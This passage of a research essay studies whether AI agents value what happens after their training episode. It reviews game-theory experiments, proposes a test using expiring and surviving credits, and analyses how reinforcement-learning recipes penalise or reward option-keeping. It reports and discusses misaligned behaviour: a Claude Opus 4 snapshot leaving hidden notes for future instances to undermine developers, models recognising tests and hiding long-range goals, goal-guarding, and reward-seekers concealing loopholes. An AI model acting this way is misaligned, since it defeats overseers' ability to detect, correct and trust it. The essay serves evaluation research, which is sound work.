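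The last-round rate of 56.9 per cent is hard to interpret. The larger models played only against scripted opponents, including some that always defected, and Affonso pooled all of these games. If about 59 per cent of the opponents had cooperated in round 9, Opus 4.6's usual rates of returning cooperation would produce 56.9 per cent in round 10, even if the model ignored the ending. It would be more useful to know how often the model cooperated in round 10 after its opponent had cooperated in round 9.

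The sample is also small. Each of the larger models played each scripted opponent only once in each game, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's last-round rate runs from about 45 to 68 per cent. The larger Claude models do not all behave alike either, since Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by almost half in the last round.

These results may not apply to newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Affonso found that overall cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash, while among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano.

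### Different ways to describe an ending

A model may respond to the kind of game it is in without responding to how close the end is. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, a player receives 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. People's contributions in this game fall by about 0.91 tokens per round, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

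Teo then compared a prompt that announced ten rounds with one that gave an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game, depending on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. The smaller models contributed about the same in both. But when Teo added the sentence "This is the final round", the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature except one. Teo concludes that the model associated each kind of game with a level of cooperation and did not work backwards from the end.

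However, the announcement may not have been convincing. Teo's printed example of this prompt describes a ten-round game but lists the results of only two rounds before announcing the final one. If the actual prompts were similar, they gave a model good reason to doubt that the game was about to end.

Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in larger models than these. Affonso's results do not fit a simple version of this idea, because GPT-4.1 almost always defected in the last round and the more recent Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

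Models can behave differently when the same ending is described in two equivalent ways. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) gave six models the instructions from an earlier experiment with students, in which some prisoner's dilemmas had a fixed length and others continued with a stated probability after each round. A game with a zero chance of continuing is the same as a game with one round. The students cooperated about equally often in both, but the models did not.

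| Player | One announced round | Zero chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| Average of the six models | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |

The two Claude models account for nearly all of the difference in the models' average. Each model made only about 32 decisions in each of these conditions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models may respond to wording about the future even when there is no future to play for. In any test that tells a model what will happen after the episode, the wording alone could therefore make the model keep its option.

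Some models do respond strongly to the probability that a game will end. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which models and classic strategies played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The prompt told the models to maximise their total score and gave the chance that the game would end after each round. In tournaments where this chance was 10, 25 and 75 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85.2, 76.8 and 2.2 per cent of its moves respectively, and GPT-4o mini in 87.6, 87.1 and 95.7 per cent.

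Gemini's response makes sense against an opponent that always defects once it has been defected against. If another round follows with probability δ, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) on average, and defecting throughout earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is better only if δ is more than 0.5, which is true when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75 per cent.

GPT-4o mini may have had a fixed tendency to cooperate, just as a model might have a fixed habit of keeping its options open, so its cooperation does not show that it valued something after the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, and in the tournament with the 75 per cent chance of ending, GPT-4o mini's agents died out after two of the five phases. No round was announced as the last, so the tournaments test how models respond to a shorter expected future, not what they do in a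 round they know is the last.

Backward induction can't serve as a benchmark if the players don't know when the game will end. The first version of a paper by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, released in March 2026, compared seven models' cooperation with what backward induction predicts for a 15-round game, but the prompts gave only the current round, not the total. The corrected version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), withdrew the comparison. Cooperation in rounds 11 to 15, which averaged 89.5 per cent among valid responses, could be a reasonable choice for players who expected the game to continue.

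They also found that their software had recorded empty responses as defections. Some models had used up the 1,024-token limit on hidden reasoning before they could answer, and 78 per cent of the moves recorded for Kimi K2 in this game were not its choices. In a test of option-keeping, the same error could produce whichever result the software records by default. If the software recorded an empty reply to the last offer as a refusal, a model that had run out of tokens would appear to care about the future.

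### Notes for future instances

If a model prepared something for its successors, that would be a more direct sign that it cares about what comes later. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research ran on an early snapshot of the model. In some of them, the snapshot left hidden notes for future instances of itself, trying to undermine its developers' intentions. According to the system card, these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

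A note like this gives a later instance an option and can use up steps that the current instance might have spent on its task. It therefore resembles what a beyond-episode agent would do more closely than final-round cooperation does. However, Anthropic attributed the snapshot's behaviour largely to its readiness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A model instructed to protect some goal may write notes as part of its current task, without having a long-range goal of its own.

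Comparing two versions of the same scenario would give stronger evidence. The files would remain for the next instance in one version, while in the other the model would know that somebody was going to delete them first. If the model wrote notes equally often in both, it could not have been writing them only for its successor. If it wrote them only when they would survive, it might want to help the successor or expect a reward for doing so, and this comparison would not show which.

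### Changing only what follows the end

This comparison relies on a principle that economists use to work out how much people value the future. Suppose an agent keeps its option at the last step if

h + k > x

Here x is the offer, k is the carry-over value, and h is the combined strength of every other reason to refuse, such as a habit, a rule or the hope of a better grade. If the agent refuses offers up to 0.5, the tester learns only that h + k is 0.5. The agent could have a carry-over value of 0.5 and no other reason to refuse, or a strong habit and no interest in the future.

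John Rust described the general form of this problem in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes* (1994). He studied models of dynamic discrete choice, in which people repeatedly choose among a few actions, such as replacing an ageing bus engine now or running it for another month, and each choice affects their later situation. Even an economist who knows exactly how often people choose each action in each situation cannot tell from the choices alone how much weight people give to the future, because for any weight, including zero, some set of immediate payoffs would lead to the same choices.

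Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed a way around this in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002). The economist needs two situations that differ in their future payoffs but not in the value of acting now. If people choose differently in the two, it must be because they care about the future. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord pointed out in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2020) that this condition is hard to interpret, because Magnac and Thesmar's measure of current value includes some expected future payoffs. Abbring and Daljord replaced it with a condition on the immediate payoff alone, which is easier to check, but more than one weight on the future may then still fit the data.

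Testers of AI agents have an easier task than these economists because they can decide what happens after the episode ends. If an option will disappear whatever the agent does, k is zero and only h remains. Suppose the agent refuses last offers up to 0.5 when the option survives and up to 0.1 when it disappears. Then h is 0.1 and k is the remaining 0.4.

The same method works when the agent's choices are partly random. Suppose the log-odds of refusing (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of refusing to the chance of accepting) equal (h + k − x)/σ, where σ measures the randomness. With h at 0.1, k at 0.4 and σ at 0.1, the agent refuses an offer of 0.3 in 88 per cent of runs if the option survives and in 12 per cent if it does not. The log-odds are +2 and −2, a difference of 4, so k is four times σ. To find σ, the tester raises the offer to 0.4, which lowers the log-odds by 1 in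 each condition, so σ is 0.1 and k is 0.4.

All of this assumes that changing the future does not change h, which could easily be false for two reasons. Graders may give credit for leaving something useful behind, so changing the future would also change the agent's reward for the episode. The results of Zheng and colleagues also suggest that merely mentioning the future may change how some models behave.

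### A test with two credits

To keep the wording constant, a tester could give the agent two options, only one of which lasts beyond the episode. For example, a coding agent might hold two credits, A and B, each worth an hour of computing time and neither needed for its task. When the episode ends, one credit expires and the other passes to a later user of the same codebase. Credit A passes on in half of the runs, and credit B in the other half. The instructions are otherwise identical, so every run contains the same words about the future.

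On the last step, the tester offers a small reward for spending one of the credits. An on-episode agent with no other reason to keep a credit will spend either one. An agent that cares about the later user will spend the expiring credit but may refuse to spend the surviving one. Spending a credit is also less likely than deleting a backup to conflict with a rule the model has learned, though a rule against using up other people's resources could still apply.

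The tester then varies the horizon, whether the credit survives and whom it benefits, one at a time. The score for the rest of the task should be final before the offer arrives, and the agent should know this. In at least one condition, graders should also be unable to see what the agent did with its credits. The table shows how an agent that refuses a small last offer for the surviving credit would respond to four changes, depending on its reason for refusing.

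| Reason for refusing | The offer is for the expiring credit | The agent gets a new credit if another offer comes | The credit survives but nobody can use it after the episode | Graders cannot see the credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It values what happens afterwards | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| It expects another offer | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Habit | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
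| A rule against giving up resources | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| It hopes for a better grade | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |

No single change separates all the explanations. An agent that expects another offer also prefers the surviving credit, because the other credit will expire before that offer arrives. Promising the agent a new credit removes this reason, as in the example of the sixth offer. To separate habit from a rule, the tester could explicitly permit the agent to spend the credit, which should change the behaviour only of an agent that was following a rule.

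The tester should also vary the stated horizon. An on-episode agent that is told there is a 50 per cent chance of another offer should raise its threshold for offers drawn between 0 and 1 from zero to 0.25. A model that does not change its threshold has not understood the announcement, does not believe it, or does not use it. Its refusals on the last step would be weak evidence about its goals. Wording the same ending in two ways would show whether the model also has the inconsistency that Zheng and colleagues found.

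If the agent's choice depends on whether the credit survives, changing the beneficiary shows what the agent cares about. The credit could go to the current user, to a stranger, or to a later instance of the same model. An agent that keeps the credit for any user may just want people's work to go well. Keeping it only for later instances of itself would be more worrying, because that could be a step towards scheming. The tester could also make the surviving credit worth ten hours instead of one. An agent that cares about the beneficiary's work should usually demand more to give up the larger credit, while an agent with a fixed habit should not.

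A variation of the test can detect even a very small carry-over value. The tester tells the agent to give up one of its two credits and gives the same reward for either. An on-episode agent has no reason to prefer either credit, so if the labels are balanced it should keep the surviving credit in about half of the runs. An agent with any carry-over value above zero should always keep it. The tester can measure the strength of this preference by offering a larger reward for giving up the surviving credit. If the extra reward is 0.1, the on-episode agent gives up the surviving credit, but the agent with k = 0.4 still keeps it.

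However, a model that keeps the surviving credit without giving up any reward provides weak evidence of a worrying goal, because a helpful model may do the same out of ordinary tidiness. That explanation becomes less plausible the more reward the model gives up to keep the credit.

### How many runs the test needs

The number of runs depends mainly on whether the agent still has its option at the last step. Suppose a tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the agent refuses with probability p₁ in one condition and p₂ in the other, the approximate number of runs needed in each condition is

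n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the five-offer example, an agent with k = 0.4 ends 8.5 per cent of full runs with its reserve unspent when the reserve will survive. Suppose it does so by mistake in 2 per cent of runs when the reserve will not survive. The tester then needs about 180 runs per condition. If every run starts at the last offer, the agent refuses 40 per cent of offers when the reserve will survive and still 2 per cent when it will not, so the formula gives about 15 runs per condition. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed for such small samples. Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on a large-sample approximation, requires about 18. The original condition and the four changes in the table would therefore take about 90 runs in total, compared with about 900 if each run began at the first offer.

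If an episode starts at the last offer, it has only one decision, and a habit from long tasks may not appear. To avoid this, the tester can draw many sequences of five offers in advance and use only those in which the first four are all below 0.5, which is one sequence in 16. Both kinds of agent should refuse these four offers, since their thresholds are at least 0.5 until the last step. They then still have their reserve at the fifth offer, which can be anything between 0 and 1. Choosing the sequences beforehand also avoids studying only the agents that happened to keep their reserve until the last offer.

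Small offers are better for finding small carry-over values. An agent with k = 0.1 refuses only 10 per cent of offers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so the tester would need about 135 runs per condition to distinguish it from one that refuses 2 per cent. If every last offer is 0.05, the same agent should refuse almost all of them, and a few runs would be enough. The tester can then raise the offer to measure k. In the version where the agent must give up one credit, 20 runs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an agent that keeps the surviving credit four times out of five.

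These numbers are calculated as if every run were independent, which is reasonable only for conclusions about one scenario. Eighteen runs with the same prompt may show only how a model responds to that prompt. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that wording can have a large effect in a bluffing game. When they replaced the original instructions with a formal description of the same rules, GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing on low-value hands rose from 8 to 67 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 59 per cent. The option test should therefore use several unrelated tasks and include all the conditions in each. If there are six tasks and a model refuses more often for the surviving option in all of them, the probability of a result this consistent by chance is about 3 per cent.

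The tester should record empty or unreadable replies as missing, and check whether they are more common in some conditions. The tester should also ask the agent which credit would survive and whether it expected another offer, but only after the last choice, because asking earlier could draw attention to the purpose of the test. Wrong answers would show that the agent had not understood the conditions, although right answers would not prove that it had acted on them.

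### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises the test may accept every offer to hide a long-range goal. If an agent with k = 0.4 does this in half of its runs, its refusal rate at the last offer falls from 40 to 20 per cent, and the tester needs about 44 runs per condition instead of 15. If it does this in nine runs out of ten, the rate falls to 4 per cent and the tester needs about 1,140 runs per condition. If it does this in every run, the test cannot detect the goal, however many runs the tester does.

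A model that recognises the test may also refuse to spend the credit because it thinks the tester wants to see consideration for later users and it wants a good evaluation. Hiding the credits from the graders should remove this motive, but only if the model believes that nobody else is watching. A tester could check for the motive by using the method of Højmark and colleagues to give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether graders reward keeping credits. If the copies choose differently, beliefs about grading are at least part of the explanation.

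The prisoner's dilemma is a poor choice for a test that models shouldn't recognise. Textbooks explain that rational players defect in the last round, so a model may repeat that answer or deliberately depart from it. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that models often wrote about the time horizon and their opponent's likely strategy when explaining their moves, and in many cases worked out which classic strategy they were facing. An offer of a spare credit at the end of a routine coding task is less recognisable, especially if similar offers also appear mid-task and in ordinary use.

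Testers can check how well the method works on models whose goals they have set themselves. They could train one copy of a model to value what later users can do, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did with their grid-world agents, and train another copy only on the reward within each episode. The test should distinguish the two. They could then train the first copy to accept small offers whenever it believes it is being tested, and measure how realistic the test must be before that copy refuses them again. If the test cannot detect a carry-over value that the testers trained into a model, then not finding one in another model is weak evidence that none exists.

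## Whether training on the last steps penalises keeping options

Carlsmith's basic argument implies that training should work against an agent that refuses its last offer, because refusing gives up reward within the episode. The mathematics of the usual training methods suggests that this pressure is often weak, and common ways of scoring language models weaken it further. Training may therefore not have removed most such refusals before a tester looks for them.

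### The push at a single choice

Suppose that on the last step an agent cashes out with probability p and otherwise holds its option. Cashing out earns x, and holding earns nothing. Let θ be the log-odds of cashing out. Policy-gradient methods, the family that developers mostly use for reinforcement learning on language models, change θ after each run in proportion to the reward multiplied by a slope. The slope measures how fast the log-probability of the chosen action rises with θ. It is 1 − p if the agent cashed out and −p if it held. Averaging over the two actions gives

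p × (1 − p) × x + (1 − p) × (−p) × 0 = p(1 − p)x

The agent only faces this choice if it still has its option. If that happens with probability q, the average push towards cashing out is

push = q × p(1 − p) × x

The factor p appears because the agent has to try cashing out to learn that it earns reward. An agent that almost always holds almost never cashes out, so training has very little to reinforce. The table shows the push for a forgone reward of 0.3 and the number of updates needed to raise the chance of cashing out to 50 per cent, assuming that the learning rate is 1 and every update follows the average push exactly.

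| Chance of cashing out (p) | Push if the agent always reaches the choice | Updates needed if q = 1 | Updates needed if q = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 44 | 280 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 360 | 2,300 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 3,400 | 21,000 |

The last column uses the chance that an optimal agent still has its reserve at the fifth of five offers. With twenty offers, the chance that it still has its reserve at the last one is only 1.9 per cent, and the most settled habit in the table would take nearly 180,000 updates to correct. Changing the learning rate would change the absolute numbers but not the ratios between the rows.

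Refusals of small offers are the hardest to train away, although they are the most useful to a tester. For example, the agent with a carry-over value of 0.4 might choose slightly randomly, with log-odds of (x − 0.4)/0.1 of cashing out when offered x. It would then accept an offer of 0.4 half the time, and the push from training would be 0.1. It would accept an offer of 0.05 only 3 per cent of the time, and the push would be 0.0014, about seventy times weaker. Training on a range of offers would therefore mainly affect how the agent responds to offers it already often accepts.

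These figures treat the last choice as if it had its own parameter. In a neural network, the same weights influence many choices, so training on other choices can make the model more or less likely to hold at the last step. A model that has learned to use up leftover resources in one kind of task may do so in another without further training. But suppose a single tendency to hold governs all 50 steps of a coding task. If giving up the backup lowers reward by 0.02 on average at each of the first 49 steps and raises it by 0.3 at the last, the total push towards holding is 0.98, against 0.3 towards giving up the backup. Training then strengthens the tendency to hold, unless the network learns to treat the last step differently.

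Developers can strengthen the correction by writing examples of agents cashing out at the end and training the model to imitate them. The push is then 1 − p, which is close to 1 for an agent that never cashes out by itself. Developers could also start runs just before the last offer, which would raise q to nearly 1. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a training method that starts runs partway through for a different purpose. When every attempt at a task fails, the method gives the model the opening part of a successful run and lets it continue from there, lengthening the opening until some attempts succeed. A developer is unlikely to take either step by accident, so one who has never thought about leftover options has probably not trained much against keeping them.

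### One score for the whole run

Many language models now learn from a single score for each run. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, the model attempts the same task several times. Training then calculates an advantage for each run:

advantage = (score of the run − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives every token in a run the same advantage. If the run did better than average, all its tokens become more likely, including those in which the model decided to leave a credit unspent at the end.

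The rest of the score doesn't bias the choice at the last step, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Suppose the agent has already earned y for its task. The y adds p(1 − p)y to the push when the agent cashes out and subtracts the same amount when it holds, so the two cancel, but only on average over many runs. If half of all runs pass a task worth 1 point, the random variation in task scores can easily hide a reward of 0.3 for cashing out. With p at 0.1, training needs about 31 runs that reach the last choice before the average push is as large as its random error. With p at 0.001, it needs about 2,800.

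Another obstacle is that training may rarely sample a run that cashes out. *DAPO* uses groups of 16 runs. If every run reaches the last choice and p, the probability of cashing out, is 0.001, only 1.6 per cent of groups contain a run that cashes out. The other groups have nothing to compare holding with. Even when a run does cash out, these methods limit how far one update can move a probability. In an example from *DAPO*, the usual setting lets an action's probability rise only from 0.01 to 0.012. *DAPO* loosens the limit on increases because the limit particularly holds back unlikely actions.

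In some groups, the choice at the end would have a clear effect on training. If all 16 runs solve the task and only one also cashes out, dividing by the standard deviation gives that run an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others −0.26, whether the extra reward is 0.01 or 0.9. But *DAPO* drops groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, since runs with equal scores produce no gradient. A developer who added a reward for cashing out but kept this filter would discard the groups in which that reward has the clearest effect.

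In many present-day tasks, an agent loses no reward by holding. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training that scores only the final answer. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, the published recipe for part of its Nemotron 3 Super model's training, runs tests on the agent's code and gives either full reward or none. An agent that passes the tests gets the same reward whether or not it has spent its credit, so x in the formula is zero, and so is the push. Training like this leaves whatever tendency the model already had, apart from side effects of what it learns elsewhere.

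### Runs that training leaves out

Some runs don't contribute to the update. When a run hits a limit on length, turns or time before the agent has submitted an answer, developers can either count it as a failure or mask it, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss that training uses to calculate the gradient.

Masking became popular partly because of *DAPO*. By default, *DAPO* had penalised overlong answers, which risked punishing sound reasoning just for being long. Masking these answers raised the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 per cent. *DAPO* later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

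Several recipes for training agents also leave such runs out. According to the documentation of rLLM, a library for training agents, the training of its coding agent DeepSWE masked runs that exceeded the length limit or timed out. NVIDIA switches on the filter for overlong runs in both software-engineering stages, the second of which allows up to 200 turns. In *VeriGraph* (2026), a run by a data-analysis agent contributes nothing to training if the agent hasn't submitted an answer before its turns run out.

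Training doesn't correct an agent for still holding an option when a masked run ends. If 90 per cent of the runs that end with an unused option have hit a limit, masking them removes 90 per cent of the training pressure against keeping options. The masked runs are also the closest training examples of time running out, because their end came from outside. The model's behaviour when time runs out must then come from what it learned elsewhere, for instance in the middle of runs that it finished by itself.

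Masking can also train an agent to carry on instead of submitting an answer. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, but one run is going badly and has only a 20 per cent chance of success. Before division by the standard deviation, submitting an answer has an expected advantage of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Running into the limit has an advantage of zero if developers mask the run, and −0.5 if they count it as a failure. With masking, training therefore makes the agent less likely to submit in such situations and more likely to carry on. An agent trained this way may reach its limit with resources unspent because it has learned to put off finishing.

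The experiments partly support this reasoning. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of models that write code, found that masking more of the overlong answers made answers grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking 30 per cent of them had almost the same effect on growth as masking all of them. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that masking lengthened answers when the limit was 20,000 tokens but shortened them when it was 8,000. Neither study tested whether agents kept their options open.

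Developers are still changing how they treat runs that hit the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that in the last stage of training, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, a model did better and gave shorter answers when overlong answers were penalised. *AgentOmnia* discards tasks on which too many trial runs hit the limit before reinforcement learning begins, so fewer training runs end suddenly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a project in which many good runs were so long that masking removed most of the data, and learning stopped until the developers raised the limit. A tester therefore has to ask how a model's developers treated sudden endings to know whether it has had any training on them.

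### Crediting the agent for time it never had

Training can even reward an agent for keeping its options at the end. Pardo and colleagues recommend a method with this effect for tasks that have no natural end, where developers use time limits only to vary the agent's experience. They call it partial-episode bootstrapping. The algorithm keeps an estimate v of how much reward will follow each state. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, it updates its estimate towards

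r, if the task itself has ended, for instance because the robot has fallen

r + γ × v(s′), in all other cases, including when time has run out

Here γ is the discount factor. An agent that is in a good position at the time limit gets credit for the reward it could have earned if the run had continued.

Applied to the reserve, this estimate plays the role of a carry-over value. Suppose offers between 0 and 1 would keep coming at every step if the run went on, and γ is 0.99. The value w of an unspent reserve then satisfies

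w = 0.99 × (1 + w²)/2, so w = 0.868

An agent trained this way should refuse any offer below 0.868, including the last one before the time limit. If that last offer is 0.3, the training push towards accepting it is p(1 − p) × (0.3 − 0.868). This is negative, so training makes holding more likely. The equation for the 0.868 threshold is the same as for an on-episode agent that always has a 99 per cent chance of another offer.

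Pardo and colleagues report that a simulated Hopper trained with this method on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. (The section of their paper on the experiment itself gives 300 steps for training.) The time-aware Hopper was the same robot with the same task, but its training treated the time limit as a true end rather than an interruption, and it learned to throw itself forward in the last steps.

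The agent may even give up reward within the episode. In the grid world with goals worth 20 and 50 points, the agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always heads for the 50-point goal, even from squares where it can't reach that goal in three steps and would score better by staying still.

This makes the incentivized episode longer than 200 steps only if predictions count towards it. Carlsmith leaves out a supervisor's predictions, and the value estimate is also a prediction, although an algorithm makes it. No update to the Hopper depended on anything an action caused after step 200 of its run, so by his definition the incentivized episode ends there. He concedes that if predictions were perfect, one could plausibly extend the episode to cover the predicted consequences.

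Under a strict reading of the definition, the Hopper that keeps its balance at step 200 would count as a beyond-episode agent. Training rewarded it for this, because partial-episode bootstrapping adds an ordinary estimate of the reward it would have earned after that step. The estimate comes from real rewards in other runs, where a robot in a similar position at, for example, step 50 went on hopping. Training can therefore favour goals beyond its own horizon. The reader who objected to Carlsmith's phrase "by definition" made the same point, but relied on imagined tools for reading a network's goals.

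Bootstrapping at time limits matters less for GRPO, which has no value estimate and so cannot credit a run for what might have followed. Other methods, including the one Pardo and colleagues used, do have a value estimate. A tester should therefore find out whether the developers bootstrapped at time limits before treating an unused option as evidence of an unintended goal.

### Which algorithms learned to give

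If an option survives into the next training episode, keeping it may bring the agent reward later in training. Krueger and colleagues tested which learning algorithms respond to this kind of incentive. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its reward on the current step by 0.5 and raises its reward on the next step by 1. The agent earns 0 per step if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. Carlsmith's example, in which an agent takes 1 for itself or passes 10 to the next day's agent, has the same structure with larger numbers.

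With the discount factor set to zero, each step was in effect its own episode, and the agent was supposed to ignore the next step.

| Training method | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method | To defect |
| Population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth | Often to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement |
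| REINFORCE with a second REINFORCE that adjusts the agent to maximise its total over several steps | Often to cooperate, but only if the total covered more than one step |
| Q-learning, which records the average reward for each action | To cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs that began from a specially chosen starting point, and otherwise to defect |

The gradient calculation explains the first result. Whatever the agent inherits from its previous step, defecting earns 0.5 more reward than cooperating, so the push towards defection is p(1 − p) × 0.5. The inherited reward cancels out, as does the score for the rest of the task. Carlsmith wondered whether an agent in a good episode would earn more than it expected, which would strengthen the generosity that had led there. A simple policy gradient doesn't have this effect, because it strengthens defecting in a good episode even more.

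Q-learning can go wrong because it compares each action's average reward. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for −0.5. Cooperation can then look no worse than defection, although it earns 0.5 less at any given step. This result depended on how the agent started. Krueger and colleagues gave it an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

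Population-based training is the more relevant warning for developers, since they also compare versions of a model and keep the best. If a version inherits the credits it saved in earlier runs, that comparison could favour versions that save. Many training environments prevent this kind of carry-over. NVIDIA's recipe, for example, starts a separate container for each coding run, so a backup left in one run doesn't normally help the next. If a shared codebase persisted between runs, the backup could help later ones.

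### What an agent learns when holding costs it reward

Suppose training does apply enough pressure that an agent with a carry-over value of 0.4 now accepts every last offer. It may have learned only a rule, such as "use up spare credits before finishing". In that case it still has the carry-over value, and may keep a backup or an unused permission in a task that the rule doesn't cover. Or its goal may have narrowed to exclude anything after the episode ends. It should then give up unfamiliar kinds of option as readily as credits.

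The agent might also be goal-guarding, meaning it accepts because it expects that refusing would lead to changes in its goals. It would give up any kind of option in training, but keep its options once it was confident that nobody would retrain it. All three agents earn the same reward on the training data, so the reward alone can't determine which one training produces.

However, a goal-guarding agent does not always need to comply. If it refuses every time, its probability of accepting, p, is close to zero, and a policy gradient has almost no instances of accepting to reinforce. The agent needs to accept mainly if developers look at its choices or train it on examples of accepting. A model that understood its training in detail might know this, so it is risky to infer from consistent refusal that a model is not strategic.

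Goal-guarding is possible only once a model understands that it is in training, so the same penalty is more likely to remove a long-range goal if it comes before then. Carlsmith also doubts that gradient descent could easily turn a short-range goal into a long-range one that motivates scheming, because each of its tiny changes has to improve the reward. He compares this to adjusting the brain of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family, where it is hard to see which tiny change would make the man care about the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, since intuitions about what small steps can achieve have often been wrong.

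The two kinds of goal may be much closer together in a model that wants reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward-seeker wants reward in the current run, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker also wants it for other runs, such as all those that use the same weights. Turning one into the other may only require changing which runs the model regards as its own. Training that penalises the wider goal might therefore narrow it before the model learns to protect it, but a narrow goal might widen again later for the same reason.

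The case for expecting the narrower goal depends largely on episodes that affect one another. Some developers have a model report, in a separate episode, whether it cheated in an earlier one. A model that wants future runs to earn reward may hide a successful trick so that developers don't close the loophole, and it then scores badly for honesty. When several copies work on one codebase and each is scored on its own part, a copy that helps the others can lose reward. Trying to influence how developers will grade later runs also uses steps and risks a penalty. Each of these situations makes x in the gradient formula greater than zero. A model that wants reward would often face such temptations, whereas one that wants something unobtainable in training, such as a world full of paperclips, would have little reason to misbehave there.

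Goal-guarding also takes skill, because a model has to work out what training rewards and can make serious mistakes, such as believing that training is over when it isn't. Thinking about later episodes uses up reasoning that could have gone into the task. A model that cares about the next few runs but not about the distant future has no reason to resist a change that will take effect only later.

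However, models may start out with the wider goal. Their training texts usually present an AI system as a single character with one name, and developers often train a consistent personality across all conversations. A model that comes to want reward may want it for that whole character. If its training episodes are isolated from one another, the wider goal doesn't reduce its reward, so the goal could survive training without the model protecting it.

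Developers' checks could also favour goal-guarding models. A model that cares about later runs has a reason to pass safety tests and reach deployment, while an on-episode reward-seeker gains nothing from being deployed and may cheat openly. Both kinds of reward-seeker already pay close attention to how people grade them, which is much of what goal-guarding requires. After deployment, a goal that extends beyond the episode could also spread through notes that one run leaves for another.

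A tentative estimate published in 2026 weighs these arguments for reward-seeking models in the near future:

| Kind of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, with goal-guarding | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, without goal-guarding | 20% |

These estimates are one analyst's judgements, not measurements. They apply only if a model is a reward-seeker of one of these kinds, so they are not probabilities that a given model is a schemer. The analyst thinks on-episode goals are more likely, partly because they expect training episodes to interact more than now and near-future models to be poor at goal-guarding.

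The first expectation deserves particular attention because the published recipes described above mostly run each attempt separately and score only its result. Keeping an option for later then doesn't lower the score, so training creates little pressure to move from the 20 per cent case to either of the others. More interaction between attempts would increase that pressure, but it could produce guarded goals as well as narrower ones.

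Researchers could test directly what the penalty teaches. They could train a model to value what carries over after an episode, penalise it for keeping one kind of option at the end, and then offer it small rewards for giving up options of another kind. If it refused, it would have learned only a rule about the first kind. If it accepted, they could repeat the offers after convincing it that no further training would follow. Refusals that appeared only then would point to goal-guarding, meaning that the model had accepted the earlier offers to keep training from changing its values.
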